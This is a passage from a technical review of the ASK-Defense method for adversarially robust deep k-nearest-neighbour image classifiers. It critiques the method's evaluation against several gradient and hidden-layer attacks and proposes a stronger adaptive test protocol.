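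RAILS also relies on nearest neighbours. For each input, it finds the closest training images in every class, makes many randomly altered copies of them, repeatedly selects the copies closest to the input, and takes a vote among the closest 5%. Its accuracy was 52.01% under PGD and 45.5% under the ASK-Attack, which targeted only the initial search for neighbours. An attacker who also accounted for the altering and selection of copies might do better, so 45.5% is a less reliable estimate of RAILS's robustness than 37.8% is of the DkNN's.

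Under the ASK-Attack, the DkNN remains more accurate than the softmax output on the same network, by about nine points in *ASK* and five in *RAILS*. Part of this lead may be real, but the ASK-Attack is a single gradient method, and earlier attacks also made the vote look safer than it was. In *ASK*, AdvKnn and the soft threshold left the DkNN with about 54% accuracy when both blocks voted. PGD on the softmax left it with less in both of the other papers, so the older attacks on the vote may have been weaker than an attack that ignored it, as Papernot and McDaniel's was on MNIST.

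## ASK-Defense under attacks that know it

ASK-Defense changes only how a network is trained. Wang and colleagues assume the defender controls training but not the deployed model, so the defender adds no random noise, filter or credibility check at prediction time. The attacker faces an ordinary network and DkNN, and any attack on a DkNN can run against it unchanged. In their white-box tests, the attacker knows every setting of the DkNN.

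A CIFAR-10 image of a truck illustrates the defence. On an adversarially trained network, ASK-Attack leaves the image with four wrong neighbours out of five. On a network trained with ASK-Defense, the same attack changes only one neighbour, and the vote is still "truck". The average improvement over the whole test set is smaller.

### Accuracy under ASK-Attack

Wang and colleagues ran ASK-Attack on networks trained in three ways, with a budget of 8 and five neighbours per layer. They retuned the attack's temperature and layer weights for each network, as an informed attacker would. The table gives the DkNN's accuracy in per cent.

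| Dataset and voting layers | Adversarial training | With soft nearest neighbour loss | ASK-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, third block | 35.1 | 38.3 | 42.7 |
| CIFAR-10, fourth block | 36.7 | 41.7 | 43.6 |
| CIFAR-10, both | 41.0 | 41.9 | 45.9 |
| Imagenette, third block | 34.4 | 32.1 | 37.9 |
| Imagenette, fourth block | 26.7 | 30.3 | 30.6 |
| Imagenette, both | 34.5 | 34.1 | 35.8 |

ASK-Defense has the highest accuracy in every row. It beats plain adversarial training by 5 to 8 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1 to 4 on Imagenette. As with the PGD results, some of this lead could come from a larger training budget.

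The middle column helps identify what causes the gain. At the fourth block, where both added losses act, the soft nearest neighbour loss gains 5.0 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.9 for ASK-Defense, and 3.6 points on Imagenette, compared with 3.9. The 0.3-point gap on Imagenette is too small to count as a difference. ASK-Defense has a clearer advantage at the third block, where it leads by 4.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.8 on Imagenette.

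This comparison is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues don't say whether they maximised or minimised the soft nearest neighbour loss. Frosst and colleagues mostly maximised it, which mixes the classes. Wang and colleagues describe it as a regulariser that improves features and generalisation, which fits maximising it. But the five-point gain at the fourth block fits minimising it better, since mixing trucks with automobiles should hurt a vote among neighbours. If they maximised it, the middle column isn't a rival way of clustering the classes, and neither these results nor the earlier ones under PGD can separate the effect of clustering from that of the extra attack in training. Anyone who repeats the experiment should first establish which one Wang and colleagues did.

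### The two older attacks

Wang and colleagues also attacked the three CIFAR-10 networks with AdvKnn, which trains a small network to imitate the vote, and with Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 soft-threshold attack. They argue from their mutual-information bound that ASK-Defense should resist attacks not used in its training, and they offer these tests as evidence.

| Attack and voting layers | Adversarial training (%) | With soft nearest neighbour loss (%) | ASK-Defense (%) |
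|---|---|---|---|
| AdvKnn, third block | 58.9 | 55.85 | 61.4 |
| AdvKnn, fourth block | 50.5 | 41.15 | 53.4 |
| AdvKnn, both | 54.1 | 45.45 | 56.45 |
| Soft threshold, third block | 60.7 | 62.0 | 62.3 |
| Soft threshold, fourth block | 50.8 | 65.3 | 68.1 |
| Soft threshold, both | 54.85 | 71.0 | 72.0 |

ASK-Defense again leads in every comparison. Wang and colleagues summarise the fourth-block results as a lead of 12 points over the soft nearest neighbour version under AdvKnn and 17 points over adversarial training under the soft threshold. Each time, they chose the weaker of the two rivals for the comparison. ASK-Defense leads the stronger rival by 2.9 points under AdvKnn and 2.8 under the soft threshold.

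The 17-point lead probably reflects the weakness of the soft-threshold attack more than the strength of the defence. At its fourth block, the ASK-Defense network classifies 68.1% of images correctly under the soft-threshold attack and 43.6% under ASK-Attack. This means that for at least 24.5% of the test images, the soft-threshold attack missed an adversarial example that exists within the budget. The corresponding figure for the adversarially trained network is 14.1%, so the defence made the soft-threshold attack worse at finding existing adversarial examples.

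A likely explanation is that the sigmoid in that attack gives almost no gradient when the chosen examples are far away. Training that moves automobiles away from trucks would therefore weaken the attack, even if a better-directed search could still succeed.

Whether the soft nearest neighbour loss appears to help also depends on which of these attacks is used. At the fourth block, adding the loss to adversarial training lowers accuracy by 9.4 points under AdvKnn, but raises it by 14.5 under the soft threshold and by 5.0 under ASK-Attack. On the network trained with both, AdvKnn is slightly stronger than ASK-Attack (41.15% accuracy against 41.7%), although it is weaker by about 14 points on the adversarially trained network and by about 10 on the ASK-Defense network. ASK-Attack is therefore not always the strongest attack, even among the three that Wang and colleagues ran.

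### TRADES, and longer attacks

When Wang and colleagues replaced the ordinary adversarial training inside ASK-Defense with TRADES, the results under ASK-Attack on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

| Voting layers | TRADES, ε = 4 (%) | TRADES with ASK loss, ε = 4 (%) | TRADES, ε = 8 (%) | TRADES with ASK loss, ε = 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third block | 64.11 | 64.63 | 37.56 | 38.30 |
| Fourth block | 64.74 | 67.58 | 30.62 | 36.92 |
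| Both | 65.26 | 67.79 | 33.08 | 40.05 |

At a budget of 8, the ASK loss adds 6.3 points at the fourth block and 7.0 when both blocks vote. At the third block it adds only 0.5 and 0.7 points for the two budgets. With ordinary adversarial training, applying the same loss at the fourth block had added 7.6 points at the third. Wang and colleagues chose the fourth block partly because a loss there seemed to protect both blocks, but whether it does evidently depends on the rest of the training.

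TRADES with the ASK loss also does only about as well at the fourth block as plain adversarial training without it (36.92% against 36.7%), and slightly worse when both blocks vote (40.05% against 41.0%). The choice of base method had about as much effect as the ASK loss. Training budgets could again explain this.

Increasing ASK-Attack from 20 steps to 100 against the fourth block lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 42.87% for the ASK-Defense network, from 36.7% to 35.96% for the adversarially trained network, and from 41.7% to 40.9% for the network with the soft nearest neighbour loss. Most of the drop came in the first 20 extra steps. ASK-Defense's lead over adversarial training stayed at 6.9 points.

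This check rules out the fault in Mustafa and colleagues' test, where the steps were too short and too few to use the budget. It suggests that the search has levelled off for this loss and these reference images. But a search can level off without finding the strongest attack, so an attacker who wants to do better would change the loss or the references before adding more steps.

### The loss that the attack maximises

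ASK-Attack maximises nearly the same quantity that ASK-Defense trains the network to keep low. The versions of the attack used in testing and training differ in their details, but both favour perturbations that lower the share of total similarity that comes from the input's own class. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a network only with the attack used to train it.

Wang and colleagues' defence also does better under the two older attacks, but that is little evidence of how it would do against a stronger attack of a different kind. The older attacks leave more than half of the images correctly classified, while ASK-Attack leaves fewer than half.

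A more specific reason to doubt the loss comes from Tramèr and colleagues, who re-examined thirteen published defences and got past every one, although the designers of nearly all of them had run adaptive tests. A recurring fault in those tests was a loss that was not *consistent*, meaning that a higher value didn't always mean a better attack. With such a loss, even a perfect optimiser can return a perturbation that fails where another would have succeeded.

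The ASK loss has this fault. Take ten classes and the temperature of 0.03 that Wang and colleagues use to attack their baseline, and suppose for simplicity that the five references of each class are equally similar to the image. One perturbation gives the truck a similarity of 0.70 to the trucks and 0.69 to all nine other classes. Its loss is

$$\log\big(1 + 9e^{-0.01/0.03}\big) \approx 2.01,$$

and the vote is still "truck", because the trucks are the closest. Another perturbation leaves the trucks at 0.70, raises the automobiles to 0.74 and puts the rest at 0.50. Its loss is

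$$\log\big(1 + e^{0.04/0.03} + 8e^{-0.20/0.03}\big) \approx 1.57,$$

and the vote is "automobile". ASK-Attack prefers the perturbation that fails.

Nine equally close rivals are unlikely, but two are enough to cause the problem. With trucks at 0.70, two rivals at 0.69 and the rest far away, the loss is 0.89 and the attack fails. With a single rival at 0.705, the loss is only 0.78, yet the attack succeeds. A lower temperature reduces the problem, so retuning the temperature for each network helps, but it can't remove the problem for every image at once.

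A margin loss avoids this problem. The attacker subtracts the similarity to the trucks from the similarity to the closest rival class and maximises the difference. In the ten-class example, the failed perturbation scores −0.01 and the successful one scores 0.04 at any temperature.

The targeted version of ASK-Attack pulls an image towards one chosen class. Wang and colleagues tested it on their adversarially trained networks, using straight-line distance, and described its performance as similar to that of the untargeted version. This is true for five of the six combinations of dataset and layers, where the two differ by at most 1.5 points. But for the third block on Imagenette, the targeted attack lowered accuracy to 29.4%, compared with 35.9% for the untargeted one.

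That 6.5-point difference is larger than ASK-Defense's 3.5-point advantage over adversarial training at the same block. The two figures use different similarity measures, so they aren't exactly comparable, but they show that a small change to the attack can matter more than the defence. Wang and colleagues report no targeted results for ASK-Defense. Their targeted attack also aims for only one class, chosen by average distance, while an attacker can try all nine and keep whichever works.

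### Neighbours that training did not search for

The deployed DkNN compares an attacked truck with the closest stored examples, whereas training compares it with a few random images from each class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 automobiles, so if training draws five of them, the chance of including any of the five closest to a given truck is about 0.5%. The loss pushes hardest against the nearest automobile in the batch, but that automobile is usually fairly typical, while the DkNN's vote depends on the few that lie unusually close.

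This makes the training attack weaker than the attack the network has to withstand. On the adversarially trained Imagenette network, with both blocks voting, accuracy under ASK-Attack was 49.1% with random references and 34.5% with exact neighbours. According to Tramèr and colleagues, many defences that add their own mechanism to adversarial training end up less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training doesn't reliably find adversarial examples.

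Wang and colleagues can reasonably reply that exact search at every update would take far too much computation, and that they did use exact neighbours when they tested the trained network. The lead over adversarial training survived, so random references in training didn't cancel the benefit under that attack. They may still have limited it, and training a small network with exact neighbours could show whether they did.

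The test attack has a weakness of its own, because it searches for references only once, around the clean image. Repeating the search while altering the image, as Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 attack does, might make it stronger.

The number of references also matters a little. Wang and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with the vote at the fourth block, using five references from the image's own class. Accuracy was 42.3% with one reference from each other class, 36.7% with five and 35.9% with nine, so the default of five was close to the strongest setting against that network. They don't report the same check for ASK-Defense, whose training may have changed how the images within each class are arranged. When they varied the number of neighbours in the attack and the vote together, ASK-Defense remained more accurate than adversarial training.

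### Layers and outputs outside the loss

Wang and colleagues placed the loss at the fourth block because placing it at the third had left the fourth unprotected, so robustness at one layer apparently doesn't carry forward to the next. For other networks, they suggest choosing the layer by comparing robust accuracy at every layer, but they acknowledge that large models would need a more efficient method.

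Only the cross-entropy part of training acts directly on the fifth block and the output, which come after the layer with the ASK loss. On CIFAR-10, the softmax output of the network trained with ASK-Defense is 40.36% accurate under PGD at a budget of 8, which is 3.2 points below the accuracy of its fourth-block nearest-neighbour vote under ASK-Attack. With adversarial training, the gap is 5.05 points. On Imagenette, the gap is 7.1 points with adversarial training and 0.7 with ASK-Defense. Wang and colleagues interpret the narrower gap as a sign that the defence strengthens both classifiers together.

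That reading needs care, because each gap is the difference between two upper bounds from different attacks. A better attack that lowered the vote's accuracy but not the output's could close or reverse the gap. If the softmax decides the label, as it does in ordinary use of the network, robust accuracy is at most 40.36%, and the 43.6% for the vote does not apply.

An attacker can also target the vote by running PGD on the softmax output and giving the resulting image to the DkNN, which takes no extra work. On the DkNN in *RAILS*, this lowered accuracy to within four points of the accuracy under ASK-Attack. The two attacks may fool the vote on different images, so an attacker who tries both could lower accuracy further than either does alone. Wang and colleagues report results for each attack on ASK-Defense only against the classifier it targets.

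The tests of ASK-Defense also cover fewer combinations of layers. For the adversarially trained network, the paper includes attacks on one block while another votes, and a test in which all five blocks vote. For ASK-Defense, it reports only the third block, the fourth, and both together, and the attack always targets the layers that vote. The tiny gain at the third block under TRADES is a reason to want the full set of tests.

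### One attack at a time

PGD can end at a different perturbation from each random starting point, so an attacker runs it several times and keeps the best result. Wang and colleagues report averages over ten trials, with confidence intervals of about 0.2 points, and an early version of the paper mentions ten training runs per experiment. Even stable averages over trials can't replace restarts against one fixed network.

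Suppose that 38% of images resist every run of an attack, and another 11.2% each have an even chance of resisting any given run. Each run then gives an accuracy of about 43.6%, and the average over runs hardly varies. Ten restarts would reduce the accuracy to almost exactly 38%, because an image in the second group has only about a one in a thousand chance of surviving all ten. The published figures neither exclude nor suggest this, and the real effect of restarts on these networks could be small.

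Wang and colleagues also don't report the share of images that withstand all of their attacks, although they had the results to compute it. With the vote at the fourth block, ASK-Attack leaves 43.6% of images correctly classified, AdvKnn 53.4% and the soft threshold 68.1%. The combined figure is therefore at most 43.6%, and it is lower if the older attacks break any images that ASK-Attack doesn't. Some such difference is likely, given the AdvKnn result for the network with the soft nearest neighbour loss.

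On the adversarially trained network, images that withstood ASK-Attack had an average gap of 0.1555 in cosine similarity between the most similar class and the runner-up, compared with 0.0519 for images on which the attack succeeded. The paper concludes that the attack does not work well on images with high intrinsic robustness. That is the natural explanation, but an attack with a poor loss would also do best on images that start near a boundary. Running a different attack on the surviving images would be necessary to tell the two explanations apart.

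The obvious attack to try is one that uses no gradients, such as the boundary attack that exposed gradient masking in one of Sitawarin and Wagner's networks. Wang and colleagues report no such test, and no AutoAttack results for the softmax output. Some defences break gradients deliberately. For example, k-Winners-Take-All, one of the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues studied, does so by replacing the network's usual activation function with a discontinuous one. ASK-Defense doesn't deliberately break gradients, but the soft-threshold results show that a network can weaken one gradient attack without being designed to.

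### An adequate test

Tramèr and colleagues recommend keeping an adaptive attack as simple as possible, with a loss that follows the classifier's real decision, and adding complexity only where a simple attack fails. They also insist that no fixed recipe suits every defence. For ASK-Defense, whose deployed form is only a network and a DkNN, a suitable test could go like this:

1. Fix the claim. State the budget, the voting layers and k, and whether the vote or the softmax gives the label. Give the attacker the weights and the stored examples.

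2. Train the controls with the same architecture, data, schedule and training budget, several times each. One control is plain adversarial training, with λ = 0. Another minimises the soft nearest neighbour loss on attacked images. A third attaches a small ordinary classifier to the fourth block and trains it on images attacked through that classifier. This last control would show whether comparing images with examples matters, or whether any adversarial training at that depth does as well.

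3. Attack the vote through a margin. With five neighbours and only trucks and automobiles nearby, the vote changes exactly when the third-closest automobile becomes closer than the third-closest truck. So for each wrong class $c$ in turn, maximise
$$M_c(\delta) = A\big(x+\delta,\, r_c^{(3)}\big) - A\big(x+\delta,\, r_y^{(3)}\big),$$
where $r_c^{(3)}$ is the third-closest stored example of class $c$ and $y$ is the correct class. If two examples alone give too erratic a gradient, average over a few more. When several layers vote, add up their margins and try more than one set of weights. Repeat the neighbour search every few steps, and check the real vote after every step, since with ten classes two votes out of five can be enough to win.

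4. Restart from random points, and from points shifted towards an image of the target class. Ten starts, nine target classes and 100 steps on 10,000 images come to 90 million passes through the network. Ten-step adversarial training uses about as many in 160 epochs. The real cost would be lower, because the attacker can drop each image once it falls.

5. Attack the softmax output with AutoAttack and with a long PGD run, and show the resulting images to the vote as well. Show the images from the attack on the vote to the softmax. Try adversarial examples made on the control networks too.

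6. Run a boundary attack, or another attack that needs only labels, on a few hundred of the images that survive. Separately, raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero.

7. Count an image as correct only if it survives every attack $a$:
$$R_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_a \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta_i^{a}) = y_i\big].$$
Do the same for the controls, with as much tuning for each of them as for ASK-Defense.

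Comparing ASK-Defense with its controls requires attacking them all with equal effort, which is easy to neglect. If a new attack lowers ASK-Defense from 43.6% to 38% and adversarial training from 36.7% to 31%, the lead is still seven points, and the ASK loss is doing what Wang and colleagues say it does. Running the attack on ASK-Defense alone could make the same drop look like a failure of the defence.

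### Reading the outcomes

If ASK-Defense keeps a lead of several points over all the controls, that would be good evidence that comparing attacked images with class-constrained references makes the vote more robust. The worst-case accuracy would still be an upper bound that a later attack might lower, but that attack would have to lower ASK-Defense's accuracy more than the controls' to overturn the result.

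If ASK-Defense beat plain adversarial training but not the control with a classifier at the fourth block, the benefit would be real, but it would come from attacking a hidden layer during training, and a defender could get it without any reference images. If the network that minimises the soft nearest neighbour loss did as well as ASK-Defense, the class constraints and the second attack would have added no measurable benefit.

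If ASK-Defense and plain adversarial training prove equally robust, the seven-point difference came from the way ASK-Attack searches. The defence would roughly double the computation for training and give no extra protection against an attacker who chooses a better loss. A lead of one or two points would be hard to distinguish from a tie without several training runs, since the choice of test images alone adds about a point of uncertainty.

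Results could also differ between the classifiers. If only the DkNN vote keeps its lead, the defence helps only systems that run the DkNN, which must store the examples and search them for every prediction. If only the softmax keeps its lead, the ASK loss would work as a regulariser for ordinary adversarial training, and the neighbours would be unnecessary after training.

If the boundary attack or the transferred examples fool a network on many images where the white-box margin attack fails, the gradients are misleading, and $R_{\text{worst}}$ for that network is probably still too high. The same is true if accuracy stays above zero when the budget is large enough to turn every image grey. In either case, the evaluators would have to find out why the margin attack fails, fix it and rerun the comparison before concluding which network is more robust.

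## Independent re-evaluations of related defences

Wang and colleagues released their code for ASK-Defense, but no one outside their group appears to have published a test of it. Outside researchers have attacked several related defences. The robust accuracy of two defences built on class centres fell from about 32% to less than 1%. Defences that combine a similar loss with adversarial training lost much less accuracy, and some remained more robust than plain adversarial training.

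### The prototype loss under its designers' tests

Mustafa and colleagues attacked the prototype loss along with the cross-entropy, using the learned class centres. This lowered their adversarially trained network's accuracy by only about two points from the 46.7% it had under PGD, and lowered the accuracy of the network without adversarial training from 27.2% to 27.09%.

This could mean that knowing about the defence hardly helps an attacker, but the prototype loss is also a poor guide for an attack. Its gradient pushes an attacked truck image away from the truck centre with a force of 1 and pulls it towards each of the nine other centres with a force of only 1/9. If the centres are evenly spread, those nine pulls mostly cancel out, leaving only a push away from the truck centre. An attacker only needs to reach one wrong class, but this loss doesn't steer the image towards any particular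 one.

They also checked for the symptoms of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues had listed, and found nothing suspicious. The comparison with black-box attacks looked especially reassuring. In one test, accuracy was 49.1% under PGD on the network itself, 71.72% on adversarial examples made on Mądry and colleagues' network, and 88.8% on those made on an ordinary VGG-19.

### How AutoAttack searches

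Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that evaluators would not have to choose step sizes and other settings for each new defence. It combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on the cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD on a margin loss, aimed at each of nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, a random search that makes up to 5,000 queries and uses only the output scores.

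Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the budget, or 16 when ε = 8. It checks its progress after 22 of its 100 steps and then at shrinking intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. This lets it search the whole region the budget allows before refining the best point it has found.

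The margin loss is called the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. It is positive only when the label is wrong. Suppose a truck has logits of 12 for "truck", 10 for "automobile" and 2 for "ship". The loss is −2/10, or −0.2. If the network multiplied all its logits by 100, the loss would still be −0.2. The probability of "automobile", however, would fall from 12% to about $10^{-87}$, which is too small for single-precision arithmetic, and the gradient of the cross-entropy would become zero. (The targeted version that AutoAttack uses replaces the closest rival with a chosen class and changes the denominator slightly.)

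Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and do not present it as the strongest possible attack.

### The prototype loss under stronger attacks

With a perturbation budget of 8, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of a network trained with the prototype loss to 0.28%. Croce and Hein also ran ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy loss with better settings (100 steps, five restarts and three step sizes), and this alone caused much of the drop.

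| Attack | Prototype loss (%) | Plain adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, steps of ε/10 | 17.04 | 44.93 |
| PGD, steps of ε/4 | 13.79 | 44.83 |
| PGD, steps of 2ε | 4.39 | 46.46 |
| AutoAttack | 0.28 | 44.04 |

The first row uses the same step size as Mustafa and colleagues, who took only ten steps. Changing the step size alters the result by less than two points for the adversarially trained network, but by almost 13 for the prototype network. The most effective step size against the prototype network would normally be far too large. A step of 2ε can move a colour value from one edge of the budget to the other. Croce and Hein describe PGD with such steps as an informed random search, and they link its success to defences whose gradients are a poor guide.

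So the gradients were probably misleading to some degree, even though the checks showed no sign of it. The checks would have missed it here too, because Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 33.91% accuracy and was much weaker than the white-box attacks. The symptoms that Athalye and colleagues list are useful for detecting gradients that are nearly useless. In this experiment, the gradients were good enough for white-box attacks to beat a black-box attack, but a short search using them still missed most of the adversarial examples.

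Croce and Hein do not state whether the network they tested was trained on adversarial examples, so it is unclear which version this was. They used a publicly available ResNet-110 with a clean accuracy of 89.16% and give its originally reported robust accuracy as 32.32%. Neither figure appears in Mustafa and colleagues' tables. The 32.32% is closer to the results without adversarial training (27.2% to 37.3% under the iterative attacks) than to those with PGD training (46.0% to 51.8%). The collapse is therefore strong evidence against the prototype loss as a defence by itself, but weaker evidence about the adversarially trained version and its 46.7%, since that version may never have been tested with AutoAttack.

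### Max-Mahalanobis centres

Pang and colleagues (2020) also gave each class a centre, but took the centres from a formula, the Max-Mahalanobis distribution, instead of learning them. Training pulls each image's features towards the centre of its class, and the network outputs the class whose centre is nearest. This method is closer to a nearest-neighbour vote than Mustafa and colleagues' network, which normally classifies by softmax.

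Tramèr and colleagues chose this defence to represent those that replace the usual training loss. Pang and colleagues had run no adaptive attack. They had treated the negative distances to the centres as logits, applied a softmax and run standard attacks on the cross-entropy. Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200. This gives the wrong classes probabilities of around $10^{-87}$, as in the example with the rescaled truck logits, so the gradient that PGD follows was almost zero.

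They first tried dividing the logits by a large constant, which had defeated an earlier defence with the same peculiarity. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 24% to 18%. They then dropped the softmax and attacked the quantity that decides the label. For each wrong class $i$ in turn, with $g(x)$ for the image's features and $\mu_i$ for the class centre, they minimised

$$L(x) = \|g(x) - \mu_i\|^2.$$

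The gradient of this loss does not vanish when the wrong centre is far away. An attack using this loss reduced accuracy to less than 0.5% with a budget of about 8.

Tramèr and colleagues left it as an exercise for readers to find out whether PGD on a plain margin between logits would also bring the accuracy towards zero. Croce and Hein's results show that it does for the version without adversarial training. With five restarts and 100 steps, each a quarter of the perturbation budget, accuracy was 85.73% under PGD on the cross-entropy and 0.54% when only the loss was changed to the margin.

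The ASK loss is less exposed to this fault. Two cosine similarities can differ by at most 2, so at a temperature of 0.03 the exponents differ by at most 67. Single-precision arithmetic can still represent $e^{-67}$, which is about $10^{-29}$. But the softmax output of a network trained with ASK-Defense has no such limit, and Wang and colleagues attacked it only through the cross-entropy.

### Attacks through the hidden layers

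In an early attack on the DkNN, Papernot and McDaniel tried to match a guide image of another class at the first layer, and mostly failed on digits. Tramèr and colleagues used the same idea at a deeper layer against a different defence, a generative classifier for CIFAR-10 that used features from a VGG network and had a detector for suspicious inputs. They picked a clean image of another class and changed the attacked image until its VGG features were as close as possible to that image's. This worked every time, and because the classifier and the detector both relied on those features, one attack fooled both. A kNN vote at a late layer of an ordinary network may also be vulnerable to this kind of attack. Adversarial training should make such matching harder, because it limits how far the features can move.

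Yu, Gao and Xu, in *LAFEAT* (2021), built a general attack that goes through hidden layers. It works as follows:

1. Freeze the target network and train a small classifier on the output of each of its blocks.
2. Choose the block whose classifier helps the attack most. This was usually the second-to-last one.
3. Run a PGD-like attack on a weighted mixture of that classifier's logits and the network's real logits, after dividing each set by its own margin so that the gradients don't vanish.
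4. When the image fools the hidden classifier, put all the weight on the real output.
5. Repeat with different weights, and aim at each wrong class in turn.

The attack reduced the same prototype network's accuracy to 0.06%, or to 0.03% with more computation. The network was most vulnerable at the sixth block from the end. In the ResNet-110 that Mustafa and colleagues describe, this block lies between two of the points where they apply their loss, so separating the classes at those points did not protect the layers in between. An untargeted version of the attack needed about 160 steps to match 1,000 steps of Auto-PGD on the margin loss.

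Using the hidden layers in the attack made much less difference on networks with real robustness. A TRADES network was 53.08% accurate under AutoAttack and 52.94% accurate under the strongest version of LAFEAT. For a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, the figures were 49.21% and 49.09%. If ASK-Defense's robustness is real, an attack on its softmax output might therefore gain little from going through the fourth block. If LAFEAT did much better than AutoAttack there, that would be a reason to doubt the robustness.

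### A detector built on neighbour distances

Neighbours can also serve to detect attacks, as with the DkNN's credibility score. Ma and colleagues (2018) studied *local intrinsic dimensionality*, which measures how an input's neighbours are spaced. If $r_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest image in a batch of clean images, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

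With k = 4, an image with neighbours at distances 2, 3, 4 and 5 has a value of 2.4. An image with neighbours at 4, 4.5, 4.8 and 5 has a value of 10.8, because it has no close neighbours and several at nearly the same distance. Ma and colleagues found that adversarial examples tended to have higher values than clean images. They computed the measure at every layer and trained a simple classifier on the results to tell the two apart.

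They did not propose this as a defence, but they argued that it was hard to evade. Their adaptive attack added a term to lower the measure, and it never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues explain that it failed because the gradient accounts only for the current neighbours, while the best way to lower the measure may involve a completely different set.

Athalye and colleagues then ignored the detector and, with a budget of about 4, made adversarial examples that the network misclassified with high confidence. Accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of these images as benign, compared with 98% of unmodified ones. A summary table in the same paper gives 5% accuracy at twice the budget. High-confidence examples probably evade the detector because they lie deep inside the wrong class, where they have close neighbours again.

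As with the DkNN on digits, an attack that ignored the defence succeeded where the designers' adaptive attack had failed. This suggests that credibility scores can be unreliable, since an image deep inside the wrong class would also have neighbours that agree on the wrong label. The result is less relevant to ASK-Defense, which trains the network and adds no detector. The explanation about changing neighbours does apply to ASK-Attack, which chooses its references once and keeps them. Its class constraints reduce the problem, because the references include nearby images of every wrong class from the start.

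### Relatives that train on attacked images

ASK-Defense includes ordinary adversarial training, so the fairest comparisons are with defences that also train on attacked images. Croce and Hein tested four that involve hidden features:

- Mao and colleagues (2019) added a triplet loss to adversarial training, which pulls an attacked image towards an example of its own class and away from an example of another.
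- Kumari and colleagues (2019) trained the hidden layers of adversarially trained networks to resist attacks.
- Pang and colleagues combined their Max-Mahalanobis centres with adversarial training.
- Zhang and Wang (2019) trained on images perturbed to move their hidden features as far as possible from those of clean images, a method called feature scattering.

The table compares the networks under PGD on the cross-entropy loss (100 steps, each a quarter of the budget, with five restarts) and under AutoAttack, both with a budget of 8. Leads over plain adversarial training are in percentage points.

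| Training method | PGD (%) | Lead | AutoAttack (%) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 44.83 | – | 44.04 | – |
| With triplet loss | 49.59 | +4.8 | 47.41 | +3.4 |
| With hidden-layer training | 51.75 | +6.9 | 49.12 | +5.1 |
| With Max-Mahalanobis centres | 56.04 | +11.2 | 43.48 | −0.6 |
| Feature scattering | 66.79 | +22.0 | 36.64 | −7.4 |

None of these defences collapsed like the two that were not built on ordinary adversarial training. But the two largest leads under PGD disappeared on re-evaluation, and feature scattering was clearly worse than the method it was meant to improve. ASK-Defense leads its baseline by 8.7 points under PGD on the softmax output at the same budget. That lead is between the sizes of those that remained and those that disappeared, but four cases are too few to predict whether it would remain.

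The triplet loss is the most similar to ASK-Defense, since it also pulls attacked images towards their own class at a hidden layer, and it kept most of its lead when re-evaluated. Feature scattering resembles ASK-Defense's second attack, which also works through hidden features. However, ASK-Defense uses labels in that attack and also trains on ordinary cross-entropy attacks, so it is less likely to prove far less robust than adversarial training.

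Differences between the networks make the leads uncertain. The plain, triplet and hidden-layer networks are all WideResNet-34-10, but they come from different laboratories, and the training recipe alone can matter more than a lead of three to five points. In the same tests, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from a public library reached 49.25%, and a larger WideResNet whose training stopped before it overfitted reached 53.42%. The Max-Mahalanobis network is a small ResNet-32, so the WideResNet is a demanding baseline for it. But its 43.48% is about the same as the 43.21% of a ResNet-18 trained with a fast form of adversarial training, so there is still no sign that the centres helped.

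Adding a defence to adversarial training can also lower accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues studied one such defence, thermometer encoding, which represents each colour value as a row of ones and zeros. Its designers trained the network on an attack made for this encoding and reported 80% accuracy at a budget of about 8. Under a better attack, accuracy fell to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack used in training. ASK-Defense's random references are a milder form of the same weakness, but its cross-entropy attack is standard.

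Yu and colleagues ran a small experiment that comes close to isolating the effect of attacking hidden layers during training. They trained two WideResNet-32-10 networks with ordinary adversarial training. In one, they also attached a classifier to the output of each block and trained these classifiers adversarially. Neither network used class centres or reference images.

| Training | Clean (%) | PGD, 100 steps (%) | LAFEAT without hidden layers (%) | LAFEAT (%) |
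|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 79.56 | 47.06 | 41.21 | 41.05 |
| Output and hidden layers | 83.53 | 47.17 | 41.50 | 41.26 |

Yu and colleagues see this as evidence that robust hidden layers improve overall robustness. The gain under attack is only 0.1 to 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from variation between training runs. Clean accuracy rose by four points, so the extra classifiers may have helped in another way. If the result holds for VGG16, ASK-Defense's 8.7-point lead at the softmax output must come from something other than attacking a hidden layer in training. It could come from the comparison with reference images, a larger training budget, or a loss surface on which PGD works poorly. The experiment did not test a nearest-neighbour vote, which might benefit more from training at the layer where the vote takes place.

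These cases make it unlikely that a stronger attack would reduce ASK-Defense's accuracy to zero. They are much weaker evidence that its lead over adversarial training would hold, since two of the four leads in Croce and Hein's tests disappeared when the attack used a better loss and search.

### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack has become the usual standard for evaluating robustness, and *Less is more*, an undated paper on adversarial attacks, calls it the most used framework. Singh and colleagues (2025) and Li and colleagues (2026) both reported results under AutoAttack and PGD, and in both cases the comparison with rival methods looked less favourable under AutoAttack.

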